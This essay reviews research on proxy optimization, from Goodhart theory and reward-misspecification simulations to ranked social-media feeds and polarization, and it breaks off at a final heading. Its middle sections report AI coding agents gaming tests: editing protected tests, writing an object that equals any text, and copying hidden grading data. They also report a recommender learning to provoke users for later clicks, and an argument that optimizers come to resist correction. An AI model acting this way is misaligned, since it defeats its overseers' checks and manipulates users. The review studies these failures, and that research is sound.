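The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a 2026 paper, thinks that compactness is the wrong condition. He uses an example with two attributes, x and y, which could be happiness and beauty. True utility is x + y, neither attribute can go below 0, and the limit is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20,

so each extra unit of an attribute costs twice as much as the one before. The best feasible state has x and y both at about 3.32, which gives a utility of 6.64. If the proxy is x alone, the optimizer pushes y down to 0 and x up to about 4.25, and true utility ends at 4.25.

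Whether this is a failure depends on the starting point. From (3, 3), utility falls from 6 to 4.25. From (2, 2), it rises from 4 to 4.25, so people are better off even though the proxy ignored half of what they value. Neth credits the lower bound for this second result, writing that it "rescues us." Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain why utility falls in one and rises in the other.

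Neth also thinks the compactness requirement excludes too much. Suppose there is a limit to how bad things can get, as there is for someone who thinks human extinction is the worst possible outcome and only finitely bad. Then for any u below that limit, the requirement U(s) ≥ u rules nothing out, and the set in the theorem contains every state that meets the resource limit. Because the theorem disregards the floors at this step, that set is unbounded below and so isn't compact. Yet proxies can obviously fail for people who hold this view. He shows this by passing x + y through an S-shaped curve that keeps utility between 0 and 1. The order of the states stays the same and the optimizer ends up in the same corner, but the theorem no longer applies.

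He proposes two conditions in its place:

- **Minimal Balance.** In every feasible state where true utility is highest, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor.
- **Actual Balance.** Some omitted attribute is above its floor now, and every feasible state in which that attribute is at its floor is worse than the present.

Under Minimal Balance, optimizing the proxy never gets you the best outcome. Under Actual Balance, it leaves you worse off than if you had done nothing. In the example, Actual Balance holds from (3, 3), because no state with y = 0 has a utility above 4.25, but it fails from (2, 2). Neth's everyday case is a university department that rewards publication counts. The department can gain by giving up a little significance per paper for more papers, but if the papers become worthless, no number of them makes up for it.

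Actual Balance is a more useful test than compactness because we can apply it to a particular system and starting point. It is also much easier to satisfy. But it gives only the direction of the change, so a proxy that makes everybody very slightly worse off meets the condition just as well as one that ruins them.

### The same example with different floors

Neth measures the loss as the true utility of the starting state minus that of the state that maximizes the proxy. We produced the figures below by keeping his example, starting from (3, 3), and changing only the floor of y. The row for a floor of 0 uses Neth's result, and we calculated the others.

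| Floor of y | Final value of the proxy, x | Final true utility | Loss from the starting utility of 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 0 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 1.75 |
| −3 | 4.31 | 1.31 | 4.69 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 | 11.68 |

The optimizer, the proxy, the resource limit and the starting point are the same in every row, so the differences in damage come only from the floor. With a floor above 2, people would end up better off.

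Lowering the floor from 0 to −10 raises the proxy's final value by only 1.7% but makes the loss almost seven times as large. The proxy can never pass 4.33, because x can't exceed the base-2 logarithm of 20, which is about 4.32. An owner who watched only the proxy would see a small late improvement, and a lazy optimizer might stop before reaching it. But large companies do pursue gains of that size. Meta, for example, announced a 3% rise in conversions.

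An attribute can also reach its floor when the proxy includes it. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes a restaurant agent that buys ingredients and prepares meals. Its owners trained it on two goals, the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on both. If the balance between them is wrong, the highest-scoring state can be one that sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals. Because the agent's job is narrow, this outcome does little harm outside the restaurant.

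### A bound that holds for any proxy

We can state the role of the floor more generally. Let R be the system's reachable set over some period, starting from s₀. Wherever the system leaves the world, that state is in R. So

loss ≤ U(s₀) − (the lowest U of any state in R).

The bound holds for any proxy, however cleverly the system pursues it, and even if the system is trying to do harm. If outcomes are partly random, R must include the unlikely states too. If the world would have changed anyway, the utility it would have had without the system should replace U(s₀).

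The bound is often loose. In Neth's original example, the worst state that respects the floors is (0, 0), so the bound from (3, 3) is 6, but the actual loss is only 1.75 because optimizing x keeps x high, which preserves part of the utility. With a floor of −10 for y, the bound is 16 and the loss is 11.68. The gap always equals the final value of the proxy, which can't exceed 4.33, so the bound becomes a proportionally better estimate as the floor drops.

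This supports the skeptic if R is small. If no reachable state is worse than mildly bad, no proxy can produce a disaster, and we don't have to predict what the optimizer will do. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a related result. If the machine leaves every attribute omitted from the proxy unchanged, and the proxy values the remaining attributes as the person does, then every gain in the proxy is a gain for the person. They add that this is hard to arrange, because the omitted attributes are numerous and mostly unknown. Neth also allows that a lack of control might prevent proxy failure, though he thinks it unwise to count on this.

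The length of the period matters too. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can guarantee steady improvement if they revise the proxy at regular intervals and always include the attributes that matter most at that moment. This holds only if the machine doesn't waste resources or change the world too much between revisions. In effect, frequent revision keeps the reachable set small. Neth objects that this requires people to measure every attribute, when they use proxies because they can't. He prefers a cruder rule, under which people stop optimizing once things get worse and then look for a better proxy. They would have to notice the decline, and he admits that the effects may arrive late. The skeptics' claim that people stop harmful uses also assumes that people notice the harm.

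### Why a few actions can reach many states

A system with only one or two kinds of action can still have a large reachable set. Suppose two machines have two buttons each. On the first, one button adds 1 to a counter and the other does nothing. On the second, one button prints a 0 on a strip of paper and the other prints a 1. After ten presses, the counter can be in 11 different states and the strip in 1,024. After thirty presses, the counter can be in 31 states and the strip in more than a billion. Both machines have the same number of buttons, so the difference comes from what each press does.

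Repetition therefore enlarges the reachable set most when each action builds on the last. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) describes a simulated recommender with almost no freedom. In each of 100 rounds, it shows the user one item, represented as a single number. The user answers only that they want a higher or lower number, and the algorithm moves the next item in that direction by a step that shrinks over time. The step size is the only tunable parameter. The user has a fixed underlying taste, but what they ask for drifts towards what they have already seen.

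El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 step sizes at random and scored each one twice, once using the user's real tendency to drift and once using a test that badly underestimated it. The two scores had a correlation of 0.8, so the test would look like a decent proxy. But the step size that did best on the test, 0.19, had a real score of only 986, while the highest real score was 56,539, at a step size of 0.31.

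So a system with one dial lost 98% of the value it could have delivered, partly because of how the score is scaled. The score for each round is 1/(0.00001 + d²), where d is the distance between the item and what the user currently wants. A perfect match earns 100,000 and a miss of 0.1 earns only about 100, so the same behaviour would produce a much smaller loss on a less steep scale. The score also can't fall below zero, and only one simulated user is affected. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't treat the result as compelling evidence that this happens in practice, but it is enough to refute the idea that severe divergence needs a wide choice of actions.

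Other people's reactions can also enlarge the reachable set. When other traders follow a program's sale with their own, the program's reachable set includes a lower price than it could have caused alone. If a ranker shows a post and readers organize a boycott in response, the boycott is in the ranker's reachable set. Determining R therefore requires knowing how people will respond. The skeptic can fairly answer that reactions often counteract an optimizer's effects, since buyers step in when a price looks too low and people who dislike a feed close it. Which kind of reaction is stronger depends on the market or audience and can't be determined from the theory alone.

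### Empowerment as a measure of reach

Researchers who study robots and organisms already have a way to put a number on reach. Klyubin and co-authors introduced it in 2005 under the name "empowerment". Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as the capacity of the channel that runs from an agent's actions to what the agent later senses:

empowerment = the maximum of I(A; S) over all ways of choosing A.

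Here A is a sequence of n actions, S is the sensor reading after the last one, and I(A; S) is their mutual information, the number of bits of information the reading gives about the actions. If each sequence has only one possible outcome, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable end states. After ten presses, the counter has an empowerment of about 3.5 bits and the strip of paper has 10 bits.

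Klyubin and co-authors' first example was a maze in which an agent can move in four directions or stay put. Ten steps allow 5^10 sequences, almost ten million. On an open floor these lead to only 221 different squares (our arithmetic), or about 7.8 bits, and walls would lower the number further. The number of possible behaviours therefore doesn't determine how much reach an agent has.

This makes empowerment better than a count of actions, but it misses much of what matters for harm because it includes only the influence that the agent can sense. A feed ranker senses clicks and scrolling, and a user who slept eight hours may produce the same clicks as one who slept four. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) separates control over the world from control over observations, and finds that the two are equal only if the states an agent can reach all look different to its sensors. A ranker cannot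 meet that condition. To measure its reach, we would have to replace S with the things people value, which nobody measures.

Empowerment also doesn't measure how bad the states are. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) calls it "a measure of possibility, not actual reward". A switch between an ordinary day and a nuclear war has one bit of empowerment, the same as a light switch.

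Empowerment also gives little weight to unreliable effects. Suppose one button does nothing and another has a 1% chance of causing ruin. The standard formula for the capacity of such a channel gives an empowerment of about 0.005 bits, because someone who saw only the outcome would, on average, learn almost nothing about which button was pressed. Empowerment measures the ability to steer the world rather than the ability to disrupt it, and this difference matters a great deal for narrow optimizers.

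Definitions of empowerment also differ in when actions are chosen. Klyubin and co-authors fixed the whole sequence in advance, while *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) lets each action depend on everything that has happened so far. The second definition suits rankers better because they respond to every click. Salge and colleagues report an example in which such feedback increases empowerment.

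### Is severe divergence the default?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) claims that under strong optimization, harmful divergence is the "plausible default" for general-purpose AI, which seems to leave little room for floors. The paper relies on theorems by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, who write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the error. The theorems concern what happens to G as we select more strictly from a large pool of candidates, such as possible versions of an algorithm, keeping the top 10% by proxy score, then the top 1%, and so on.

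The answer depends mostly on how often the error is enormous. If errors follow a normal distribution, huge ones are so rare that a high score remains a sign of a good candidate even under very strong selection. If errors follow a power law, huge ones are much more common, and the very top scorers are mostly candidates with a huge error. For power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough guide. When the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.9, keeping fewer than about the top 49% of candidates can backfire. At 0.99, the limit is about 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

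When G lies evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors follow a power law, the average of G rises with selection, then drops sharply to the level that random picking would give. To get an average that falls without limit, El-Mhamdi and Hoang had to let G be infinitely negative and make the errors most extreme where G was worst. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that goal and error are independent. When extreme values of both are rare, they find the same kind of effect as with independence. They also construct a case with frequent extreme errors in which over-optimization occurs.

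Maier and colleagues concede that nobody can measure the distribution of the error ξ, because nobody can write down G. They expect the bad kind because human preferences are complex, and the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves unconstrained. They then argue that as systems become more agentic, optimization favours behaviour that enlarges the reachable set, such as gathering resources, staying switched on and resisting correction. They expect this to end in an irreversible loss of control.

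Both steps assume a system that can affect a great deal. An error can grow along many dimensions only if the system affects many dimensions. G can fall without limit only if outcomes have no floor, since the average of G over a set of candidates can't be lower than G for the worst candidate, and the harm that candidate can do is bounded as before. Maier and colleagues say explicitly that they are writing about general-purpose systems, and they don't claim that any of this applies to an ad ranker. I think the part about divergence does apply, because an ad ranker's proxy omits as much as any other. The conclusion about the size of the loss would need a separate argument about what ads can do to people. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest how such an argument might go, in a discussion they call somewhat speculative. Feedback between an algorithm and its users may itself produce the extreme errors,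 even if the algorithm never learns from new data.

Of the theoretical work, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) comes closest to supporting the skeptics. Its main result is that a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical number of bits of information about what people want. A companion result, "Goldilocks' Law", is that however few bits people can supply, some proxy lets a sufficiently constrained agent improve on the present state of affairs. This favours weak systems, but it guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, and people may well choose a different one. The result also requires the agent's capabilities to be limited, and a company can shorten a system's list of actions without reducing what those actions achieve.

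We can't enlarge the action set in any of these models while keeping everything else the same, which is the comparison Pan and co-authors made in simulated environments.

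## What do experiments that change an agent's action space show?

Researchers can write down and calculate the true objective in a simulator, which nobody can do for a real advertising market. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, used this advantage in an early systematic study of reward hacking, in which an agent raises its proxy in ways its designers didn't want. They trained agents by trial and error to maximize a flawed proxy in four simulated environments, then scored them on the true reward.

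The experiments used nine flawed proxy rewards. Some included the right terms but weighted them wrongly, such as a traffic reward that penalizes hard acceleration too lightly. Others replaced a goal with a different measure of it, such as average speed instead of commute time. One tracked speed only near a merge.

| Environment | What the agent controls | Flawed proxies tried | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
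| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Road traffic | The acceleration of one or more cars | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| COVID response | Raise, lower or keep restrictions, once a day | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | One of 18 moves and shots | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Blood glucose | The insulin dose, every five minutes | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last two columns show what happened when Pan and colleagues made the agent's neural network 100 to 10,000 times larger, depending on the environment. In the sudden cases, the true reward dropped sharply past a certain size while the proxy jumped. The agent had the same available actions at every size, so in these five failures a stronger optimizer did more damage with the same actions. Only one further test changed which actions were available.

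### Finer steps on the same pedal

For that test, Pan and colleagues returned to the traffic simulator, where the agent outputs an acceleration for each of its cars. They rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a chosen step. With a step of 1, a requested acceleration of 0.37 becomes 0, and with a step of 0.1, it becomes 0.4. A smaller step gives the agent more options, but it can still only speed cars up or slow them down.

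When the agent could take finer steps, the true reward fell while the proxy stayed about level, unlike in the usual case of proxy divergence, where the proxy rises.

The result is evidence that extra options can do harm, but it is limited because it comes from one simulator and one model size. It also concerns precision, which is only one way an action space can be broad.

Pan and colleagues got similar results without changing the action space. In the COVID simulator, they tested more of the population, which gave the agent a better view of the epidemic. The proxy reward again stayed about the same, and the true reward fell slightly. In Riverraid, they trained an agent for longer on a proxy that under-penalized jerky movement. Both rewards rose at first, but then the true reward declined. Pan and colleagues say all of these changes increase "optimization power", meaning the size of the space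 of behaviours that an agent effectively searches. Because the action space is only one of several contributors, the risk can grow even when the action space stays the same.

### One car and a whole city

In the best-known case in the study, the agent drives a car joining a highway from a ramp, and simulated human drivers control the other cars. The proxy is the average speed of all the vehicles. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Larger ones learned to keep the car stopped on the ramp. The highway cars greatly outnumber the cars on the ramp, so the average speed went up, but the average commute became much longer because the people on the ramp never got onto the highway.

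The car can choose from a continuous range of accelerations, but it did the damage with the simplest action available, stopping, which any driver can do. More precise acceleration or an extra control would not increase the harm, which depends on how many people are stuck behind the car.

The COVID policymaker has far fewer options. Each day it sees test results, but not the true number of infections, and it can move restrictions up or down one stage on a five-stage scale or leave them unchanged. These three choices affect the behavior of a whole simulated population modeled on Austin, Texas. Judged by reach, the policymaker is far more dangerous than the other agent, though having fewer options makes it look safer.

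The failure in the simulated city is less clear-cut than the traffic jam. The proxy covered public health and the economy but ignored political consequences. The larger network imposed restrictions before hospitals showed any sign of trouble, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because restrictions without visible infections may cause unrest, but someone who cares mainly about health could reasonably call it the better policy.

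The glucose case has the same weakness. The larger network gave patients more insulin and lowered their risk of a dangerous episode. The true reward fell because Pan and colleagues defined it as the expected cost to a patient who can't afford the safest treatment. At their prices, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, the extra insulin cost more than the visits it prevented. So of the five failures, two depend heavily on which true reward we accept, and the other three come from the traffic simulator.

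### Flawed proxies that did no harm

Four of the nine proxies caused no drop in the true reward as the networks grew. One under-penalized acceleration in traffic. Another gave too little weight to health in the COVID simulator, where a different proxy had led to a failure with the same three actions. The other two were in Riverraid, which has 18 actions, the largest discrete action space in the study.

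For one of the Riverraid proxies, Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible and shooting as little as possible, which they called a "pacifist run". The true reward was the ordinary game score, which a player normally earns by shooting things. The proxy and the score still rose together as networks got larger, because larger networks steered better, survived much longer, and collected points for passing checkpoints. Some agents exploited a bug that freezes the plane at the start of the level while the simulator keeps running, which earns a high pacifist reward for doing nothing.

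The correlation between proxy and true reward partly explains when reward hacking occurred. Pairs with a very high correlation produced none, and the worst hacking came from the merging car, the only case tested with a negative correlation. But hacking also occurred when the two rewards had a substantial positive correlation, so a designer who checked the proxy against past data would often have approved it.

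Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the bad agents automatically. Their detectors compared an agent's choices with those of a smaller, trusted agent and flagged it when the two differed too much. Every detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one of the five tasks. This matters for the skeptics' claim that people will notice and stop harmful systems, although the detectors were simple first attempts and people can notice some harms, such as a traffic jam, without them.

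### Restricting what language-model agents can touch

Later experiments change access more directly, because software agents built on language models work through tools that a researcher can add or remove. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives an agent coding tasks in which the code must follow a written description and pass automatic tests that contradict it. For example, the description may require a function to return 2 while the test requires 3. The instructions give the description priority and forbid changes to the tests, so an agent can pass only by cheating.

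With full access to the test files, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of tasks based on bugs in real software projects when the tests contradicted each other, and on 76% when one test had a wrong answer. On short programming puzzles where one test had a wrong answer, it cheated on only 2.9%.

Zhong and colleagues then restricted access to the tests. Hiding them brought cheating close to zero but also made the agents worse at the original, solvable tasks. Giving agents read-only access restored performance on those tasks and stopped the most obvious cheat, which was to edit the tests. This helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly cheated that way. It didn't stop agents from cheating in the code itself. In one project, a test required a value to equal two different pieces of text. GPT-5 wrote a new type of object that counts as equal to any text, which an agent can do even if it is allowed only to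 write code.

Models also cheated more on the tasks from real projects when they had more tools. The simpler set-up gave them a command line, and the richer one added a text editor and a few other conveniences. A command line can already change any file in the sandbox, so the extra tools made cheating easier but didn't make new kinds of cheating possible. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the models behave differently with tools because they were mostly trained with them.

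Adding an action sometimes reduced cheating. When Zhong and colleagues let the agents stop and ask for a human, the cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, another OpenAI model, but changed much less for Opus 4.1. These results count against the view that a smaller action space is always safer. An agent that can only submit another answer will keep submitting answers, and allowing several attempts raised the average cheating rate across the models from 33% to 38%.

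Agents also cheat when they could solve a task honestly. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that had honest solutions but also offered shortcuts, as ordinary test set-ups do. In one run, o3 had to find certain records in a large log file, which takes about eight steps. Instead, it found a folder of grading data that it hadn't been told about and copied the answers in two steps. On average, the models took a shortcut in 6.5% of runs. Removing access to such files alone cut the rate to 4.1%. Each of three other measures, such as moving the grader out of the agent's reach, had a similar effect by itself, and all four together cut the rate to 0.8%. The agents still completed about as many tasks (82.8%, against 83.2% before).

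Thaman also made the tasks harder without changing the tools or the shortcuts. The cheating rate rose for all 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0% to 1.8%, a change too small to mean much for one model, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero went from 13.9% to 22.3%. This repeats, in a different setting, Pan and colleagues' finding that harm can rise while the action space stays the same. Zhong and colleagues found the opposite effect of difficulty. Agents cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks, perhaps because an agent has to understand a complicated project before it can cheat in it.

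### The same access, used by stronger models

Stronger models get more out of the access they have. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain's study from the coding-tool company Cursor, examines a benchmark made from old bugs whose fixes are already public. An automatic reviewer judged that Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest setting, had looked up the fix in 63% of its successful runs, usually on the web and sometimes in the project's history. Jain then deleted that history and blocked the web, except for sites that supply software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

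The drop in score understates the cheating. If Opus 4.8 looked up the answer in 63% of its successes, lookups account for about 55 of its 87 points, but it lost only 14 points when it had to work alone. It could apparently have fixed most of those bugs itself, and looked up the answer anyway. Earlier models rarely did. On a related benchmark of 498 tasks, NIST, the US standards agency, found only two cases of a model successfully using later code, both by o3. The benchmarks differ, so the size of the increase is uncertain, and Jain found smaller gaps for OpenAI's models than for the newest Claude models. Still, the same permission that looked harmless with one generation of models was a serious leak with the next.

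Some of the other evidence on access is weak. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the AI evaluator METR, reports that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and over 43 times as often on another, where it could read the entire scoring function. METR adds that the second set used different supporting software and may have been harder.

After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, *The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) compared an awkward set of editing tools with an open one on seven impossible tasks. When a forged message claimed to give permission, GPT-5.6 Sol changed the protected tests in none of seven runs with the awkward tools and two of seven with the open ones. It never changed them without the forged message. If the tools made no difference, both edits would fall in the open-tools group by chance about 23% of the time. Zhang also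 points out that the open tools gave the agent wider abilities as well as making editing easier.

Changing an agent's instructions is easier than restricting its actions, but the effect varies. Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating on the puzzles from 92% to 1% by rewording the prompt. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, found cheating rates of 20.8% to 76.1% across seven agents, and a prompt that stressed valid results lowered them by only about six percentage points.

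Restrictions added after training may also come too late. The models in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) learned to cheat while training with tools, then cheated on programming tasks without tools. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that removing leaked answers and network access before training reduces known shortcuts, but that agents may find others as they improve. So a company that trains a capable agent broadly and then gives it a narrow interface shouldn't assume that the interface has removed what the agent learned.

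### What nobody has varied

All of these experiments change how many options an agent has, how easily it can use them, or which files and sites it can open. None changes how much of a large real system the same actions can affect. Pan and colleagues' city is a simulation, and Thaman's sandbox has no network connection. Jain's agents did reach the real internet, but they used it to look up answers, and the study measured how this affected a test score. A false score harms whoever relies on it, but it is little evidence of the harm an ad ranker could do to the people who see the ads.

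A direct test would keep the model, the proxy and the list of actions the same, and change only what the actions affect. The COVID simulator would allow an easy version, in which an agent with the same three choices governs one district, then a city, then twenty cities whose residents travel between them. It would be interesting if harm grew faster than the population, for instance because an unaffected city can send doctors to its neighbor, but no city can spare them once every city follows the same policy. The reachable-set bound can't predict this, because it limits only the worst possible loss.

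Nobody could run this test properly on real markets or countries, because it would mean deliberately exposing some of them to the harm. Experiments that alter real social media users' feeds come closest, since the ranker can take only one kind of action but still affects people outside a sandbox.

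## Can choosing what people see harm a whole society?

When a ranker shows someone a post, that person may click on it, reply, follow a new account or change their mind, and the ranker learns from their response. People who write posts also see which ones do well and write more like them. After a few months, the ranker's earlier choices have helped shape both the posts it chooses from and the people it shows them to.

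### How a recommender can change its own users

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) named part of this loop. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. Suppose a recommender's owners score it on how well it predicts clicks. Its score can rise because it has learned more about its users or because its users have become easier to predict, perhaps because the unpredictable ones have left, and the owners can't tell which from the score alone.

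To find out when a learning system would take the second route, Krueger and colleagues built a very small test. The system has to predict two random numbers, and the best guess for both is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. Ordinary training almost never produced such guesses, because it corrected each guess only for the error in that round. The researchers then added an outer loop, which trained a population of systems side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, many systems learned to accept a worse score in one round for an easier task in the next, even though the researchers had not changed the measure of success.

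Krueger and colleagues got a similar result with a toy news service. In the simulation, showing a user an article always makes that type of user more interested in its topic, and users who dislike the top article come back less often. The researchers stress that this made some drift certain, so the experiment tested only whether the outer loop added to it. With the outer loop, accuracy improved faster, people's interests moved further, and after a few hundred steps the audience had usually shrunk to a single type of user. The extra drift appeared only in systems with an accuracy above 60%, so a test on a less accurate recommender would have missed it.

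Companies that A/B test their rankers have roughly this kind of outer loop, and it will also keep a version that scores well because of how it affected users. The toy models therefore support Christiano's view that A/B testing is more worrying than the newsfeed itself, which he compared to a toaster.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a recommender that plans ahead. User tampering means that a system changes people's opinions through its suggestions because doing so earns more engagement later. In their causal diagram, a recommendation affects what the user clicks now, as the designers intended. It may also affect the user's opinions, which affect later clicks, and the system counts those clicks as reward. If both links exist, a system that maximizes long-run reward can gain by changing the user's opinions. Designers can't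 simply remove those links, because a recommender needs a record of past responses to learn from.

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a system that makes 30 recommendations to one user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing post. They assumed that people who see posts from the other side become more attached to their own, as one well-known field study had found. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a left-wing user clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing ones. Thirty left-wing posts would get 12 clicks. If the system showed ten right-wing posts first, and they provoked the user into clicking on 70% of left-wing posts afterwards, it would get 1 click from the first ten posts and 14 from the other twenty, for a total of 15.

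The trained system found this strategy. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out which side the user was on, the second quarter showing posts from the opposite side, and the rest showing posts the user now agreed with more strongly. It did this to both left-wing and right-wing users, but not to centrists, because nothing it showed them changed their behaviour. A simple rule that tried sources at random for ten rounds and then stuck with the best one earned about as much reward, but retraining kept producing the manipulative policy.

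Three actions were therefore enough, given a user who could be provoked. But Kasirzadeh and Evans designed that simulated user, and they call their setting highly abstracted. No published study has shown a live recommender learning to change people's opinions for later reward. Google engineers did describe in 2019 how they had used reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method in this simulation, to choose among millions of videos on YouTube. There is much better evidence for the simpler effect, in which a ranker changes its own inputs without having learned to do so for later reward.

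### What happens when researchers change real feeds

Engagement is a poor stand-in for what people say they want, at least on politics. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the top ten tweets that Twitter's ranker would have shown each of 806 users in February 2023 with the ten latest from accounts they followed. The users rated all the tweets without knowing which list they came from. The ranker's choices were more emotional and more hostile to the other party, and users said they made them feel worse about that party. Users didn't prefer the political tweets that the ranker had chosen. The proxy, engagement, therefore differed in a small way from the true objective of showing people what they want, but an audit of one sitting can't show whether the bad feeling lasted.

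The largest attempt to find lasting effects took place on Meta's platforms around the 2020 American election, when outside academics worked with the company to alter the feeds of users who had agreed to take part. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, moved people from the ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first. The sample was 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA (2023), the public affairs school where Guess works. The people who were moved spent far less time on both platforms. They saw fewer uncivil posts on Facebook, but more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. Their political attitudes did not measurably change.

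Two companion experiments had the same result. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reports that cutting posts from like-minded friends and pages by about a third for 23,377 users had no measurable effect on eight attitudes. In the other experiment, researchers removed reshared posts. According to Scimex, a science news service, this more than halved the political news in people's feeds and left them knowing less about the news, but no more or less polarized.

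These results are precise, and all the effects on affective polarization, which means hostility towards the opposing party, were smaller than 0.03 standard deviations. That hostility has grown by about 1.1 standard deviations in the United States over four decades, and the experiments don't rule out ranking as a contributor. People had used their altered feeds for only about six weeks when they answered the main questions, and their friends and families were still on the ordinary feed. If hostility spreads through conversation, changing one person's feed captures only part of the effect. Facebook had also already cut back partisan material before the election.

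There is better evidence for doubting that feeds harm a whole society. Levi Boxell and his co-authors found that between 1996 and 2012 polarization grew most among the Americans least likely to use the internet. They also found that it rose in some rich countries and fell in others, though all of them went online. Feeds may have added to polarization, but it was already growing before they appeared.

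### Switching the ranker on, then off

The Meta experiment switched off the ranked feed for people who had used it for years. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also tested switching it on. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. The researchers paid 4,965 active American users to stay on one or the other, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. X had no part in the study. About half of the 1,206 users who had been on the chronological feed switched to the ranked one, and about half of the 3,759 who had been on the ranked feed switched to the chronological one.

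| Outcome (change in standard deviations) | Ranker switched on | Ranker switched off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | No significant change |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | No significant change |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | No significant change |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | No significant change |
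| Partisanship and affective polarization | No significant change | No significant change |

Of the people who switched the ranker on, 25.2% thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The share with a negative view of Ukraine's president was 7.4 percentage points higher among those who switched.

Switching off the ranker didn't reverse this, probably partly because people had changed whom they followed. The ranked feed showed users about 20% more conservative posts than their chronological feed did, 27% more from political activists and 58% fewer from news organizations. People new to the ranker began following conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues found that by the end of the study, these users' chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than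 the feeds of people who had never switched.

This is auto-induced distributional shift on a live platform, because the ranker, using a single kind of action, changed what it would later choose from. It may also explain why the Meta studies found nothing. By 2020, participants had long since built their lists of friends and pages under the ranker's influence, and those lists remained after the ranker was removed.

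Gauthier and colleagues offer this explanation cautiously. People who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways that no survey captured, and may have been easier to influence. The effect came almost entirely from Republicans and independents, so the ranker seems to have pushed people further in a direction they already leaned. It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the proxy, because X's owner has political preferences and a platform can change its ranker without telling anyone. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing posts under its previous owners, which makes a deliberate tilt less likely to explain the whole effect. X has since rebuilt the ranker, so nobody outside the company can say what the same experiment would find today.

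Affective polarization didn't change in Gauthier's study, but it did when researchers chose posts for that purpose. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) used a browser extension that reordered people's X feeds as they loaded. A language model picked out political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 users took part for ten days. For the last seven, the extension moved these posts far down one group's feeds and added about eleven a day to another's.

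People who saw fewer such posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale of 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change with about three years of the national trend. That is a fair comparison of size, but a change produced in a week may not last as the trend does. When they surveyed people the day after the experiment, the effects on anger and sadness had already vanished. The confidence intervals are also wide, running from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the group that saw fewer such posts.

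Two further results suggest that companies might not notice this sort of harm. About three quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience of X, and reposts, likes, sessions and time spent didn't differ significantly between people who saw more hostility and people who saw less. A company that watched only those four measures would have had no sign that one version of the feed was making its users dislike their neighbours. It would also have had little to lose by choosing the other version.

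### A small shift and a large number of people

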